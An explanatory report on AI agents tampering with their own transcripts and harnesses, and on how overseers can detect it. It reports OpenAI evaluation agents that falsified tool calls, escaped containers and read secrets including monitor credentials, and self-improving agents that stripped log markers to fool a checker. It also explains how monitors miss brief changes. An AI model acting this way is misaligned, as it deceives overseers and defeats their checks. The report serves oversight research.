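The investigators' first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. They found these calls only on the third visit, while following up the results of an earlier search, and then designed a new search for transcript tampering, which produced the figure of 96. A general instruction to look for deception was evidently not enough, even with the agents' reasoning available.

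The targeted search also missed cases that the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. They think this happened mainly because falsification often involved complicated background activity that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to follow. The true number is probably higher than 96.

Wijk and colleagues also looked for large, well-hidden falsification and found none, though they accept that a sufficiently successful attempt might leave nothing in the transcript to find. They argue that the gap between the crude tests they saw and tampering that erased its own traces is wide enough that they would expect to have seen some cases in between. This is reasonable, but it depends on their search being able to detect those cases, and the search sometimes missed the crude ones. The investigators also saw no messages on the board boasting of such a success,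 which would have been useful evidence, but they did not search for them thoroughly.

The investigation was also easier because the agents had little reason to hide their preparations from people. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about altering transcripts were always trying to fool the automated grader, and reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak. OpenAI's technical report on the incident reaches a similar conclusion.

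### Did the falsification affect OpenAI's logs?

The two reports, both published on August 26, appear to disagree. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but says no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
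|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 1,300, from agents in the incident | Millions of training and evaluation runs, including those in the incident |
| Period | Almost entirely July 7–13 | Training runs and evaluations before and during the incident |
| Other access | A copy of the message board and conversations with nine researchers | Its own infrastructure, graders and monitoring systems |
| Finding | At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool calls | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see |

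OpenAI had far more material than the investigators, and only OpenAI could check which records its graders and monitors used. But it did not publish the evidence behind its statement, while the investigators gave specific examples. OpenAI had probably heard of the altered transcripts, because the investigators sent it a draft with their new findings on August 19 and it returned comments the next day. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they had no chance to respond to its claim.

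The two accounts are compatible as far as the graders are concerned. OpenAI's ExploitGym grader compared flags and did not read transcripts, so a false transcript could not have misled it. This is little evidence of how a grader that does read transcripts would have fared. The investigators guess that such a grader would have used the same kind of transcript the investigators had received, including the false entries.

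The claim about monitors is harder to assess. OpenAI's monitors may read a separate record, made at a point the agents did not reach. If so, both statements are true, and OpenAI could show this by comparing that record with the 96 transcripts. OpenAI may instead have meant only that no agent changed an entry after the system had logged it. That would fit the investigators' findings, but it would be much less reassuring, because a log can accurately preserve a false output. If the monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators and "affected" has its ordinary meaning, OpenAI's statement is wrong.

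The published evidence does not show which of these is right. But some transcripts OpenAI supplied as the record of the incident are known to contain false entries, so OpenAI's statement is not assurance that those transcripts were accurate.

### How OpenAI found out, and what it changed

A security tool, not the transcripts, alerted OpenAI to the intrusion. On July 19, the tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts for the package store, and the next day the company connected that activity to the breach Hugging Face had announced on July 16. By then, Forlini notes, about a week had passed since the attack.

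OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. On June 27, a security tool detected agents probing the network, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Better records would not have prevented that decision, because the responders already had much of the relevant information.

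OpenAI's new escalation rule addresses this failure. Its monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of flagging a concern, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

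The alerts will come partly from wider monitoring of the chain of thought. OpenAI had focused this monitoring on internal coding work and has extended it to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most advanced models. It aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The company says its current monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible given how openly these agents reasoned, though OpenAI improved its detection of such behaviour with hindsight. The monitor also examines tool actions, which requires a record that the agent has not falsified.

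High-risk code must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate network controls inside and outside the sandbox. This should make it harder for an agent to reach other systems, but it may not protect the transcript. On July 9, agents escaped from their containers into the surrounding virtual machine and falsified tool calls from there. A stronger virtual machine helps with this only if the code that records tool calls runs outside it.

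OpenAI is also adding sensors on the host computers to detect unusual activity and attempts to gain extra privileges. These could supply the second observation that overseers need to detect a falsified tool call. Other additions include tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when touched, and automated tests of whether the controls still work. OpenAI now assumes that models may attack the controls themselves, and it wants several independent controls for each security goal so that an agent would have to defeat all of them.

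The events of July 19 show why it makes that assumption. Agents with access to OpenAI's cloud systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The technical report does not describe any agent using those credentials. But if an agent can use the same stolen access to reach both its environment and the sensors that monitor it, the sensors are not an independent check.

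## What happens when an agent is allowed to rewrite its own harness?

In OpenAI's July evaluations, the agents had no permission to change the code that recorded their commands, so any change to it was tampering. Self-improving agents are allowed to edit their harness, so their overseers expect changes to tools, logging and scoring code and have to decide which changes break an obligation.

### The improvement loop

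Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe one such system, usually called DGM. It starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.
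3. The system runs the new version on a set of coding tasks and scores it.
4. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. The model's weights never changed, so the gains came from the code around it, such as better editing tools. Rules about AI self-improvement often cover only retraining of the model. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that audits should also track changes to the harness, but they have not run the experiment they propose to test this.

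The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical, so DGM relies on test scores. DGM therefore tends to keep edits that raise the score, whether or not they make the agent better.

Zhang and colleagues saw this happen. Their model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without having called any tool, and they set DGM to eliminate the problem. The harness added special markers to its log whenever the model made a real call. A checker searched the model's own text for those markers, since their presence there meant the model was imitating a call. After only two rounds of modification, one version got a perfect score of 2.0. It had removed the markers, against instructions, so the checker could not detect the tool calls the model still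 invented. A version that made progress without tampering scored 1.67.

The agent could not see the checker's code during this run, and this kind of cheating was more frequent when it could. The edit looked like tidying because it moved the records of tool calls into a more structured format. A reviewer who did not know that the checker needed the markers could easily have approved it.

### Which edits count as tampering?

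*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) proposes sorting an agent's edits to its own harness by giving each case two labels, one for the part of the loop where something fails and one for the obligation the edit breaks.

The loop has five roles. Execution means configuring and running a version, evaluation means scoring or judging its outputs, and selection means choosing which versions to keep. Recording means saving versions, results and decisions, and propagation means passing code, records or memory on to later rounds.

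There are seven obligations. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Obligation | What must hold | An edit that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it | Counting any answer in the right format as correct |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it stands for | Saving a higher score than the one the test produced |
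| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows the procedure that governs it | Promoting a new version without its required validation round |
| Authorisation and access boundaries | Actions stay within what the agent may do and reach | Reading test answers that the agent is not meant to see |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected objects keep their required contents | Rewriting a file of reference answers |
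| Provenance and source attribution | Each item carries the correct source, version and run | Crediting a new version with an older version's results |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present when someone relies on the set | Leaving failed runs out of an average |

In the paper's example, an agent makes a long, mostly harmless change to its harness, but two lines replace the overall accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it. The change is labeled "Recording, Representational fidelity" because the evaluation worked, but the saved value no longer matches its result.

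DGM's missing markers are clearly a recording failure, but which obligation they violate is debatable. It could be completeness, because the log lacked entries that the checker needed, or measurement validity, because the score no longer measured invented tool calls.

Neither label depends on the agent's intent or on whether the edit raised its score. Wang and colleagues want reviewers to decide each case by comparing the harness before and after the change. That works for an overwritten score. But a reviewer may not be able to tell from the code alone which files the agent was allowed to read or which log entries somebody relies on, so people need to write both down beforehand.

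### Can a language model find the tampered edits?

Overseers could give this review to an auditor model, a language model that inspects code changes or transcripts for tampering. To measure how well an auditor performs, researchers need code changes where they already know which lines were tampered with, but real changes lack these labels.

Wang and colleagues solved this by planting edits in real, recorded changes from DGM, its successor HyperAgents, and AFlow, which searches for better workflows of model calls. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits for each change. Both edits in a pair belong at the same place in the code and appear to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks an obligation. The pairing guards against auditors that merely recognise Sol's coding style, since they would flag both edits.

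The researchers set two tasks, each with about 1,800 samples. In classification, the auditor sees the whole change and the original files and must decide whether specified lines are tampering. In localisation, it must find the tampered lines without any hint about where to look.

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Localisation: tampered edits found | Localisation: benign edits flagged | Cost of localisation test |
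|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, with extra training for this task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

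Luna is almost as accurate as Opus when someone points to the suspicious lines, but it finds fewer of them unaided. The share of tampering a model finds means little without its false alarm rate. The small Qwen model found 83.4% of the tampered edits but also flagged 81.2% of the benign ones, so its alerts barely help to tell tampered edits from benign ones. A simple classifier that relies on the words in the code reached 56.2% accuracy, not far above chance, which suggests that tampered edits don't use distinctive words.

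Auditors were also much better at finding tampering than at explaining it. In the localisation test, Sol named the correct role for 49.2% of the tampered edits and the correct obligation for 61.3%, counting missed edits as errors. An alert can point an overseer to a line of code, but a person would still need to work out what is wrong with it.

One weakness of the test is that Sol wrote the planted edits and also found the largest share of them. Pairing controls for style, but Sol and its sister models may still be better at spotting the kinds of tampering Sol tends to produce. Agents in real runs may also tamper in ways that Sol's edits do not cover, although Wang and colleagues gave it real examples as a guide.

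### Why most alerts could be false

An auditor with these error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose Luna reviews 1,000 edits, 10 of which are tampered. With a detection rate of 74.9%, it catches 7 or 8 of the 10 and misses the other two or three. With a false positive rate of 6.3%, it also flags about 62 of the 990 benign edits. Of the roughly 70 alerts, about one in nine is real.

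In general, let *p* be the share of edits that are tampered, *r* the share of those that the auditor catches, and *f* the share of benign edits that it flags. The share of alerts that are real is then

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, *f* matters far more than *r*. Replacing Luna with Sol in the example would catch one more tampered edit but raise false alarms to about 92, so only about one alert in twelve would be real. Gemini 3.7 Flash would raise only two false alarms but miss seven or eight of the ten tampered edits. If 100 of the 1,000 edits were tampered instead of ten, more than half of Luna's alerts would be real.

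Human reviewers have the same problem. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones. If those rates held when only 1% of cases were sabotaged, 1.6% of flags would be correct. The paper gives this figure as an illustration, not a forecast, because auditors who expected less sabotage might judge differently.

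The example probably overstates Luna's false alarms in ordinary use. The 6.3% comes from benign edits that Sol wrote to resemble tampering. Most harness edits, such as clarifying an error message, look much less suspicious. If Luna flagged 1% of ordinary benign edits (a guess), the 1,000 edits would produce about 10 false alarms, and over 40% of its alerts would be correct. Wang and colleagues counted a false alarm only when an auditor flagged one of the planted benign edits, so their figure leaves out mistaken alerts about the surrounding code.

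### What Luna found in real runs

After the test, Wang and colleagues used Luna, chosen for its low cost, to audit the published records of five systems. Besides DGM, HyperAgents and AFlow, the audit covered ADAS, which invents new agent designs, and ScientistOne, an automated research system. ScientistOne does not improve its own harness, but its agents edit their workspace and shared settings.

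| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Most common role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Execution (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Execution (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation (38%) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that tampering is widespread in these systems. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion implies, because the figures are counts of Luna's findings and nobody had established which changes were really tampering. The researchers checked only a sample by hand, so most of the findings rest on Luna's judgement alone.

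Counting by iteration also inflates the rates, because one iteration can contain many edits and each gives Luna another chance to raise a false alarm. If an iteration contained ten benign edits that looked as suspicious as the planted ones, and Luna's errors on them were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one of them about 48% of the time. Luna probably also overlooked some real tampering, since it missed a quarter of the planted tampering. The true rates could be well below the published ones or, in systems with few false alarms, above them.

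HyperAgents shows how hard these findings can be to interpret. Its agents can rewrite both the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes improvements (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperagents*). The official evaluator, the task data and the rule for choosing which version to build on stay fixed, partly to prevent agents from gaming their scores. If those parts did stay fixed, the findings about evaluation cannot involve edits to the official evaluator.

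Some findings may concern evaluation code that the agents wrote for themselves. In one run, an agent built a tracker to compare the scores of successive versions. A fault in such a tracker could mislead the agent in later rounds without changing the official score. Other findings may be mistakes about the code's purpose. Two of the system's tasks are reviewing research papers and grading mathematical proofs, so an auditor could mistake a change in how the agent does these tasks for a change in how the system scores the agent.

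### Tampering that later versions inherit

A coding agent that edits a test usually affects one task. In a self-improving system, each new version starts from its parent's code, so an edit can influence every version that follows. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best agent in each run and counted the findings it still carried. The final agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations lasted through runs of 80 to 100 iterations. Several of AFlow's final agents had none, but its runs lasted 20 iterations or fewer, which gave findings less time to accumulate.

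Luna's errors affect these counts, because a false alarm about an early edit would appear to persist in the same way. ADAS is not in the comparison because its published records do not show which version came from which.

Reviewers who compare each new version of a harness only with its parent have one chance to notice a tampered line. After that, later versions inherit the line, so it no longer shows up as a change. Comparing the current harness with a trusted original would show the line again, along with every legitimate edit made since the original.

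Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe two more ways unsafe code can persist. In an experiment they cite, researchers poisoned a few training tasks, which led the agent to write permanent rules that switched off security checks in later, clean tasks. Archives can also preserve unsafe versions without any attacker. If developers tighten the safety rules but keep the old scores, a version that would fail under the new rules may still look worth building on. Shah and Kathrotia recommend retesting archived versions whenever the rules change.

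### Keeping the judge out of reach

Auditors' error rates give developers good reason to limit what an agent can edit. Under Shah and Kathrotia's rule, an editable harness must never control its own permissions, grader or audit logs. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested part of this rule with two small language models. Scoring the work with an untouched outside copy of the evaluator prevented any tampering with scores from succeeding, but typical runs took 25–31% longer.

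Outside control need not reduce performance much. Shah and Kathrotia started with a simple harness that solved 2 of 40 bug-fixing tasks. When a model could rewrite the whole harness without restrictions, the new harness solved 17. When the model had to edit one module at a time, and an outside gate rejected edits that lowered accuracy or cost too much, the new harness solved 16 and used about a tenth as many tokens per task. The gate did not check for tampering, so the experiment shows only that a model can still make useful improvements to its harness under outside review.

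*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation to an agent that adapts while it works. The agent may revise the written rules it follows, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". It cannot edit the evaluator that scores its work, the gate that decides which rules to keep, the past cases used for testing, or the record of why each rule passed.

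After every turn, the evaluator scores the agent's progress and looks for a stall or a sharp drop. If a closer check confirms a problem, the harness posts a notice and saves the session as a test case. The agent can read the notice, inspect the failure and write a new rule, which takes effect on a trial basis.

The gate then replays up to three failed sessions and up to two "protected" cases, which contain behaviour that used to work. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the rule becomes permanent only if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and does not lower any score by that much in any session.

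Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without this harness in 16 pairs of runs, using four models and three benchmarks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244. It rejected 383 because of replay results. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged a protected case. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. An agent can propose a fix in good faith and still have too little evidence that it is safe to keep.

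The harness improved overall performance modestly. Average task scores were higher with it in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. In the largest test with a clear difference, the average rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Costs rose to 1.72 times the original, and runs took 1.7 to 7 times as long. Tayebati and colleagues did not test an agent that could keep every rule immediately, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from the gate.

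The gate was also weaker on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where replaying a case would have meant rebuilding its whole environment. Instead, it checked whether the original failure became less common over the next three sessions, and it did not test for damage elsewhere. It rejected no rules in those four runs.

Rules that pass individually may still lower performance when combined. In one run, the agent's advantage over its unmodified twin went from +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The harness also replays stored cases under the full set of rules, but this second check could not have detected the decline because it covers only those cases and responds only to score drops of 0.05 or more.

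The design protects against less tampering than its name suggests. It tests only how well the agent performs tasks, so a rule that made the agent's logs less useful to overseers could still pass. It also applies only to written rules, whereas DGM and HyperAgents rewrite program code.

Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent is not adversarial, so they do not defend against one that manipulates the evaluator, bypasses the workspace where it proposes rules, or stores instructions elsewhere. An agent may still be able to reach a gate placed outside its tools, as the container escapes in OpenAI's July evaluations showed. Overseers also need evidence that the gate now running is the one they approved.

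## How does security software detect hooked functions?

After an approved harness starts, other code can alter it in memory without changing its files, often by inserting a hook. Security researchers have spent more than twenty years looking for hooks in operating systems, where intruders use them to hide files and programs from a machine's owner.

### Where a call can be redirected

Hooking is an ordinary technique. Debuggers use it to pause a program at a chosen point, security products use it to inspect a file before a program opens it, and developers use it to repair software without restarting it. Intruders use it in rootkits, sets of programs that give them lasting, hidden control of a machine. A rootkit may hook the function that lists files, so that the owner sees a plausible list with a few entries missing.

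A call can be redirected in four broad places:

| Place | What the hook changes | What a detector can check |
|---|---|---|
| A table of addresses | An entry now points to a different function | Each entry against its approved value |
| The function's own code | Some of its instructions now jump elsewhere | The code in memory against a trusted copy |
| A loaded library | A different library now supplies the function | The loaded libraries against an approved list |
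| An object in an interpreted language | A name now refers to a different function | The function behind the name against the original |

The last row matters most for agents, because developers write many harnesses in interpreted languages such as Python and JavaScript. Functions in these languages are data that other code in the same process can usually replace while the program runs. This changes neither the harness's files nor the interpreter's machine code, so checking them would not reveal the replacement.

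Hooks can also sit at many levels. In *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (2005), Wang, Beck and colleagues examined ten Windows programs that hid files and found six different techniques. Four programs used the most common technique, so a detector built for any single technique would have missed at least six programs.

### Comparing code and pointers with trusted values

The simplest detector hashes a function's code while the system is believed to be clean, then recomputes the hash later to check for changes. *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) did this for the Linux kernel. Its monitor hashed the kernel's code, the code of its loaded modules (drivers and other extensions), and the system call table, which holds the addresses the kernel uses when a program requests a service. It repeated the check every 30 seconds. In tests on 12 publicly known rootkits, it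 detected each one within 30 seconds of installation.

Copilot ran on a separate card plugged into the machine. The card had its own processor, read the machine's memory without help from the kernel, and sent alerts to another computer over its own cable. Most earlier detectors ran on the machine they were checking and relied on its kernel for information. A rootkit in the kernel can give such a detector false data, and if the detector also runs in the kernel, the rootkit can modify it. This second weakness, the same-privilege problem, affects any checker that runs with the same privileges as its target. A harness that checks its own functions has this problem if the agent's commands run under the same user account.

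Frequent checks slow the machine because the card and the main processor compete for access to memory. A busy web server lost 0.84% of its throughput with checks every 30 seconds, 3.8% with checks every 5 seconds, and 13.5% with continuous checks.

Copilot covered only one of the kernel's many address tables. Petroni and Hicks (2007), in *Automated Detection of Persistent Kernel Control-Flow Attacks*, went further. Their monitor ran outside a virtual machine and checked the kernel inside it in two steps:

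1. It compared the kernel's code with a trusted copy.
2. Starting from the kernel's global variables, it followed pointers through memory to find every function pointer the kernel might use, and checked that each led to valid code.

Of 25 Linux rootkits studied, 24 made lasting changes to which code the kernel would run. The researchers could install 18 of the 25 on their test system, and the monitor detected 17 of those. Checking every second added negligible overhead beyond that of the virtual machine, which was at most about 9%. The monitor missed a rootkit called hp because hp changed no code or function pointers. Instead, hp removed a process from the list that the kernel shows to users but left it in the list of processes waiting to run.

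Both monitors can also miss brief changes. Suppose a change lasts *d* seconds, checks run every *T* seconds, and *d* is less than *T*. If the timing of the change is unrelated to the checks, the chance that a check catches it is *d*/*T*. A check that runs every 30 seconds therefore has a 1 in 15 chance of catching a two-second change.

Petroni and Hicks accepted this weakness because rootkits usually need to stay in place for a long time, but an agent's changes may not. An agent can falsify a test result with a change that lasts for one tool call, and the coding agent that removed a review requirement, merged its work and restored the requirement needed only a short gap. Monitors that respond to events suit such cases better than monitors that run on a timer. *KI-Mon* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2013) presents an event-triggered hardware monitor for kernel data that changes during normal operation.

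Legitimate changes can cause false alarms. Loading a new driver can alter an address table much as a rootkit does, and Copilot left a human administrator to decide which had happened. The same problem arises in a harness whose owners use hooks to log or block tool calls, because a detector that flags every hook will also flag theirs. Overseers therefore need a list of approved hooks, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

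### Comparing two views of the same system

Strider GhostBuster avoids part of this difficulty by looking for hidden items instead of hooks. To find hidden files, it first requests a list of files through the normal Windows functions, where a hook could remove entries. It then reads the master file table, the index of all files on the disk, without using those functions. A file that appears in the index but not in the list is probably hidden.

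Wang and colleagues call this a cross-view comparison. It examines the system from two positions at the same moment. A tool that compares the system with an earlier snapshot must instead sort through every legitimate update. Cross-view comparison raises few false alarms because legitimate programs rarely hide anything.

GhostBuster detected all 12 hiding programs in the main tests, whichever technique they used. On seven of eight ordinary machines, the file scan took between 30 seconds and 7 minutes. On the eighth, a workstation with far more data, it took 38 minutes. The scan for hidden processes took 1 to 5 seconds. The file scans from inside the running system produced no false alarms.

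The comparison works only if the hiding program has not altered both views. One rootkit, FU, removed its process from the kernel list that GhostBuster used as the truth, so the two views agreed and the basic scan found nothing. GhostBuster detected FU only in an advanced mode that read a different kernel structure, which Windows maintains for other purposes. For the same reason, two logs that get their data from one tool wrapper will agree even when the wrapper is wrong.

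A hiding program with enough privilege could also interfere with GhostBuster's direct reading of the disk. The researchers offered a version that restarts the computer from a clean CD, scans the disk, and compares the result with the list from the running system. This brought back some false alarms, because programs wrote log files and other data between the two scans. One machine had seven and the rest had two or fewer. When the researchers instead shut down an infected virtual machine and scanned its disk from the host, they found all the hidden files with no false alarms, because both scans covered the same disk contents. Anyone comparing two records of an agent's work likewise needs records that cover the same period.

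### Protecting the places where hooks go

In *Countering Kernel Rootkits with Lightweight Hook Protection*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2009) tried to prevent rootkits from changing the kernel's function pointers. This is difficult because a pointer occupies only a few bytes, while processors protect memory in much larger blocks called pages. A page that contains a pointer often contains other data that the kernel needs to change, so the page cannot simply be locked.

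Their system, HookSafe, relies on the kernel reading these pointers often but rarely changing them. It copies the pointers into separate memory pages and redirects the kernel's instructions to the copies. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, keeps those pages read-only and accepts a new value only if the same value appeared during an earlier trial run. A rootkit that changes an original pointer therefore has no effect on the redirected instructions, and HookSafe detects the change by comparing the original with its copy when the kernel reads it.

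*Securing Virtualization* (Wang, 2012) describes the tests in more detail. HookSafe protected 5,881 pointers at fixed locations, plus those in 39 kinds of object that the kernel creates as it runs. Of the nine rootkits tested, seven failed to install and two installed but could not hide anything. The largest slowdown in the benchmarks was 6.5%.

HookSafe needs to know in advance which pointers to protect and which values are legitimate. The trial run missed legitimate values for five pointers, or 0.085%, and HookSafe would raise a false alarm if a pointer changed to one of those values. This error is small for a kernel that changes little, but a self-improving agent's harness is supposed to acquire new functions, so a list of past values would be out of date almost immediately.

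### Inspecting a machine from outside

*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes a trade-off in where to place a security monitor. A monitor on the machine can inspect its software closely, but an intruder who takes over the machine can keep the monitor from detecting the attack or make it report false data. A monitor on the network is harder to attack, but it can inspect only the traffic. The paper proposes running the machine as a virtual machine and placing the monitor outside it, an approach named virtual machine introspection. The hypervisor can read all of the virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices, while software inside cannot reach the monitor unless it breaks through the hypervisor. A prototype named Livewire detected real attacks.

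An outside monitor can also fail more safely. If it crashes, the hypervisor can pause the virtual machine until the monitor restarts, whereas a machine usually keeps running unmonitored when a monitor inside it crashes.

The main difficulty for an outside monitor is interpreting the raw memory it reads. Working out which bytes represent a list of processes requires detailed knowledge of the operating system. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warn that an intruder who alters the system's data structures could mislead the monitor about the machine's state. Copilot also could not pause the machine, so it might read a structure while the kernel was updating it.

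An agent's harness would be even harder to interpret from outside. To check one Python function, an outside monitor would have to make sense of the kernel's memory, then the Python interpreter's, then the harness's own objects. The kernel monitors described here do only the first of these steps.

Outside inspection also requires trust in the hypervisor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argued that hypervisors were simple enough to get right, citing examples of around 30,000 lines of code. In his later dissertation, Wang was less confident. Xen, a widely used hypervisor, had about 230,000 lines, and a public database listed 41 security vulnerabilities in it over the three years to July 2011.

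Later designs reduce this dependence. *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate processor already built into Intel machines, so it needs no extra card. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) inspects cloud machines whose memory the hardware hides from the hypervisor. Its inspection code runs in the trusted layer that manages those machines on Arm processors. This layer can pause a machine to get a consistent picture, and it can set its own scan times, so a malicious hypervisor cannot warn an intruder that a scan is coming. RealmEye detected a hidden process and a hooked system call table, but the test used one rootkit on simulated hardware.

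### Recording events in the kernel

An agent's overseers often want to know whether a command ran, which is a simpler question than whether a pointer has changed. The kernel can record this directly, because a program needs the kernel to start another process, open a file or use the network.

On Linux, security tools increasingly collect these events with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that these programs attach to predefined hooks. Some hooks run a program before a sensitive operation finishes, so the program can block it. Others run the program afterwards and are suited to recording. The kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects any that could access memory unsafely or run forever. These checks protect the kernel from faulty programs, but they do not show that a monitoring program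 records everything its users expect.

The open-source tools Tracee and Falco use eBPF to monitor containers. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025) describes a system that can also block or modify operations based on their details. Argus, the system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), applies the approach to AI agents. It matches events in the software libraries an agent uses with kernel-level process, file and network events, which gives overseers two views of the same action.

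Argus enforces its rules in the kernel, so an agent confined to an ordinary process has difficulty tampering with it. If the agent gains control of the kernel, the same-privilege problem returns. A recorder in the host's kernel can monitor processes inside containers, which share that kernel, but generally not individual commands inside a virtual machine. A recorder inside the virtual machine could monitor those commands, but an agent that escaped from its container into the virtual machine, as some did in OpenAI's July evaluations, might be able to reach the recorder too.

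It is hard to say how well eBPF monitors perform in general. A review, *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026), found that studies differ in their applications, test methods and assumptions about deployment, so their results are difficult to combine.

### When two records disagree

Suppose a transcript shows that an agent ran a project's tests at 14:02:10 and that the command returned "pass" two seconds later. A recorder in the host's kernel, which neither the agent nor the harness can modify, shows no test process starting between 14:02:00 and 14:02:30.

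The mismatch proves that either the tests did not start as a new process on that host during those 30 seconds, or the recorder failed to log them. It does not prove tampering. Several explanations remain, and each suggests something to check:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The harness returned a stored result from an earlier run | A matching earlier run appears in both records |
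| The tests ran on another machine | That machine's own record shows them |
| The tests ran inside a process that was already open | That process read the test files at about 14:02 |
| The two clocks disagree | Other commands are out of step by the same amount |
| The recorder lost events | Other commands known to have run are missing too |
| The model wrote the result itself, without calling the tool | The tool wrapper never received a request |
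| Someone or something altered the wrapper or the transcript | The wrapper's code differs from the approved version, or another program wrote to the transcript |

The sixth explanation has a precedent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose model sometimes made up both tool calls and their results. Even the last explanation does not identify who made the change, which could have been the agent, an outside attacker, or a developer who left a testing shortcut in place.

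Overseers can make such cases easier to resolve by running a harmless command through the harness every minute. Both records should show each command. If the recorder logged the commands at 14:02 and 14:03, a general failure of the recorder is much less likely, though it could still have missed a single event.

Rerunning the tests in a clean environment would show whether the code passes now, but not whether the tests ran at 14:02. A pass would not make the original report trustworthy, because the same fault could produce a passing report for broken code.

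Even if the records agreed, the reported test result could be false. Suppose the recorder had logged a test process at 14:02:10. The tests could still have failed, and an altered wrapper could have changed "fail" to "pass" before the result reached the model. The record of process starts would look the same if the tests had passed. To tell these cases apart, the recorder would also need to capture the test program's output, or the exit code it returns to signal success or failure, before either reached the wrapper.

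## How can overseers verify that the approved code is what is running?

A hook detector compares code in memory with a trusted copy, so someone must first decide which copy to trust and show that the machine started from it. For an agent, this means checking the harness, its settings and everything beneath them, down to the operating system. Administrators first relied on lists of files on a disk for this. Later methods let someone elsewhere verify which software a machine loaded.

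### Checking files against a saved list

Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford released Tripwire in 1992 for administrators who had suffered break-ins and struggled to find all the backdoors the intruders had left. Their paper *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (1993) explains that the tool records short fingerprints, such as hashes, of the important files in a database while the system is clean. Later runs flag any file added, deleted or changed since then. Their *Experiences with Tripwire* (1994) reports that thousands of sites were using the tool by February 1994.

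A fingerprint helps only if an intruder cannot alter a file without changing its fingerprint. On a workstation of the time, finding an altered login program with the same 16-bit checksum took 0.42 seconds, and matching a 32-bit one took about four hours. Kim and Spafford then used 130 workstations to search for a match to a 128-bit fingerprint and found none after several weeks and 17 million attempts. Current systems commonly use SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit fingerprint.

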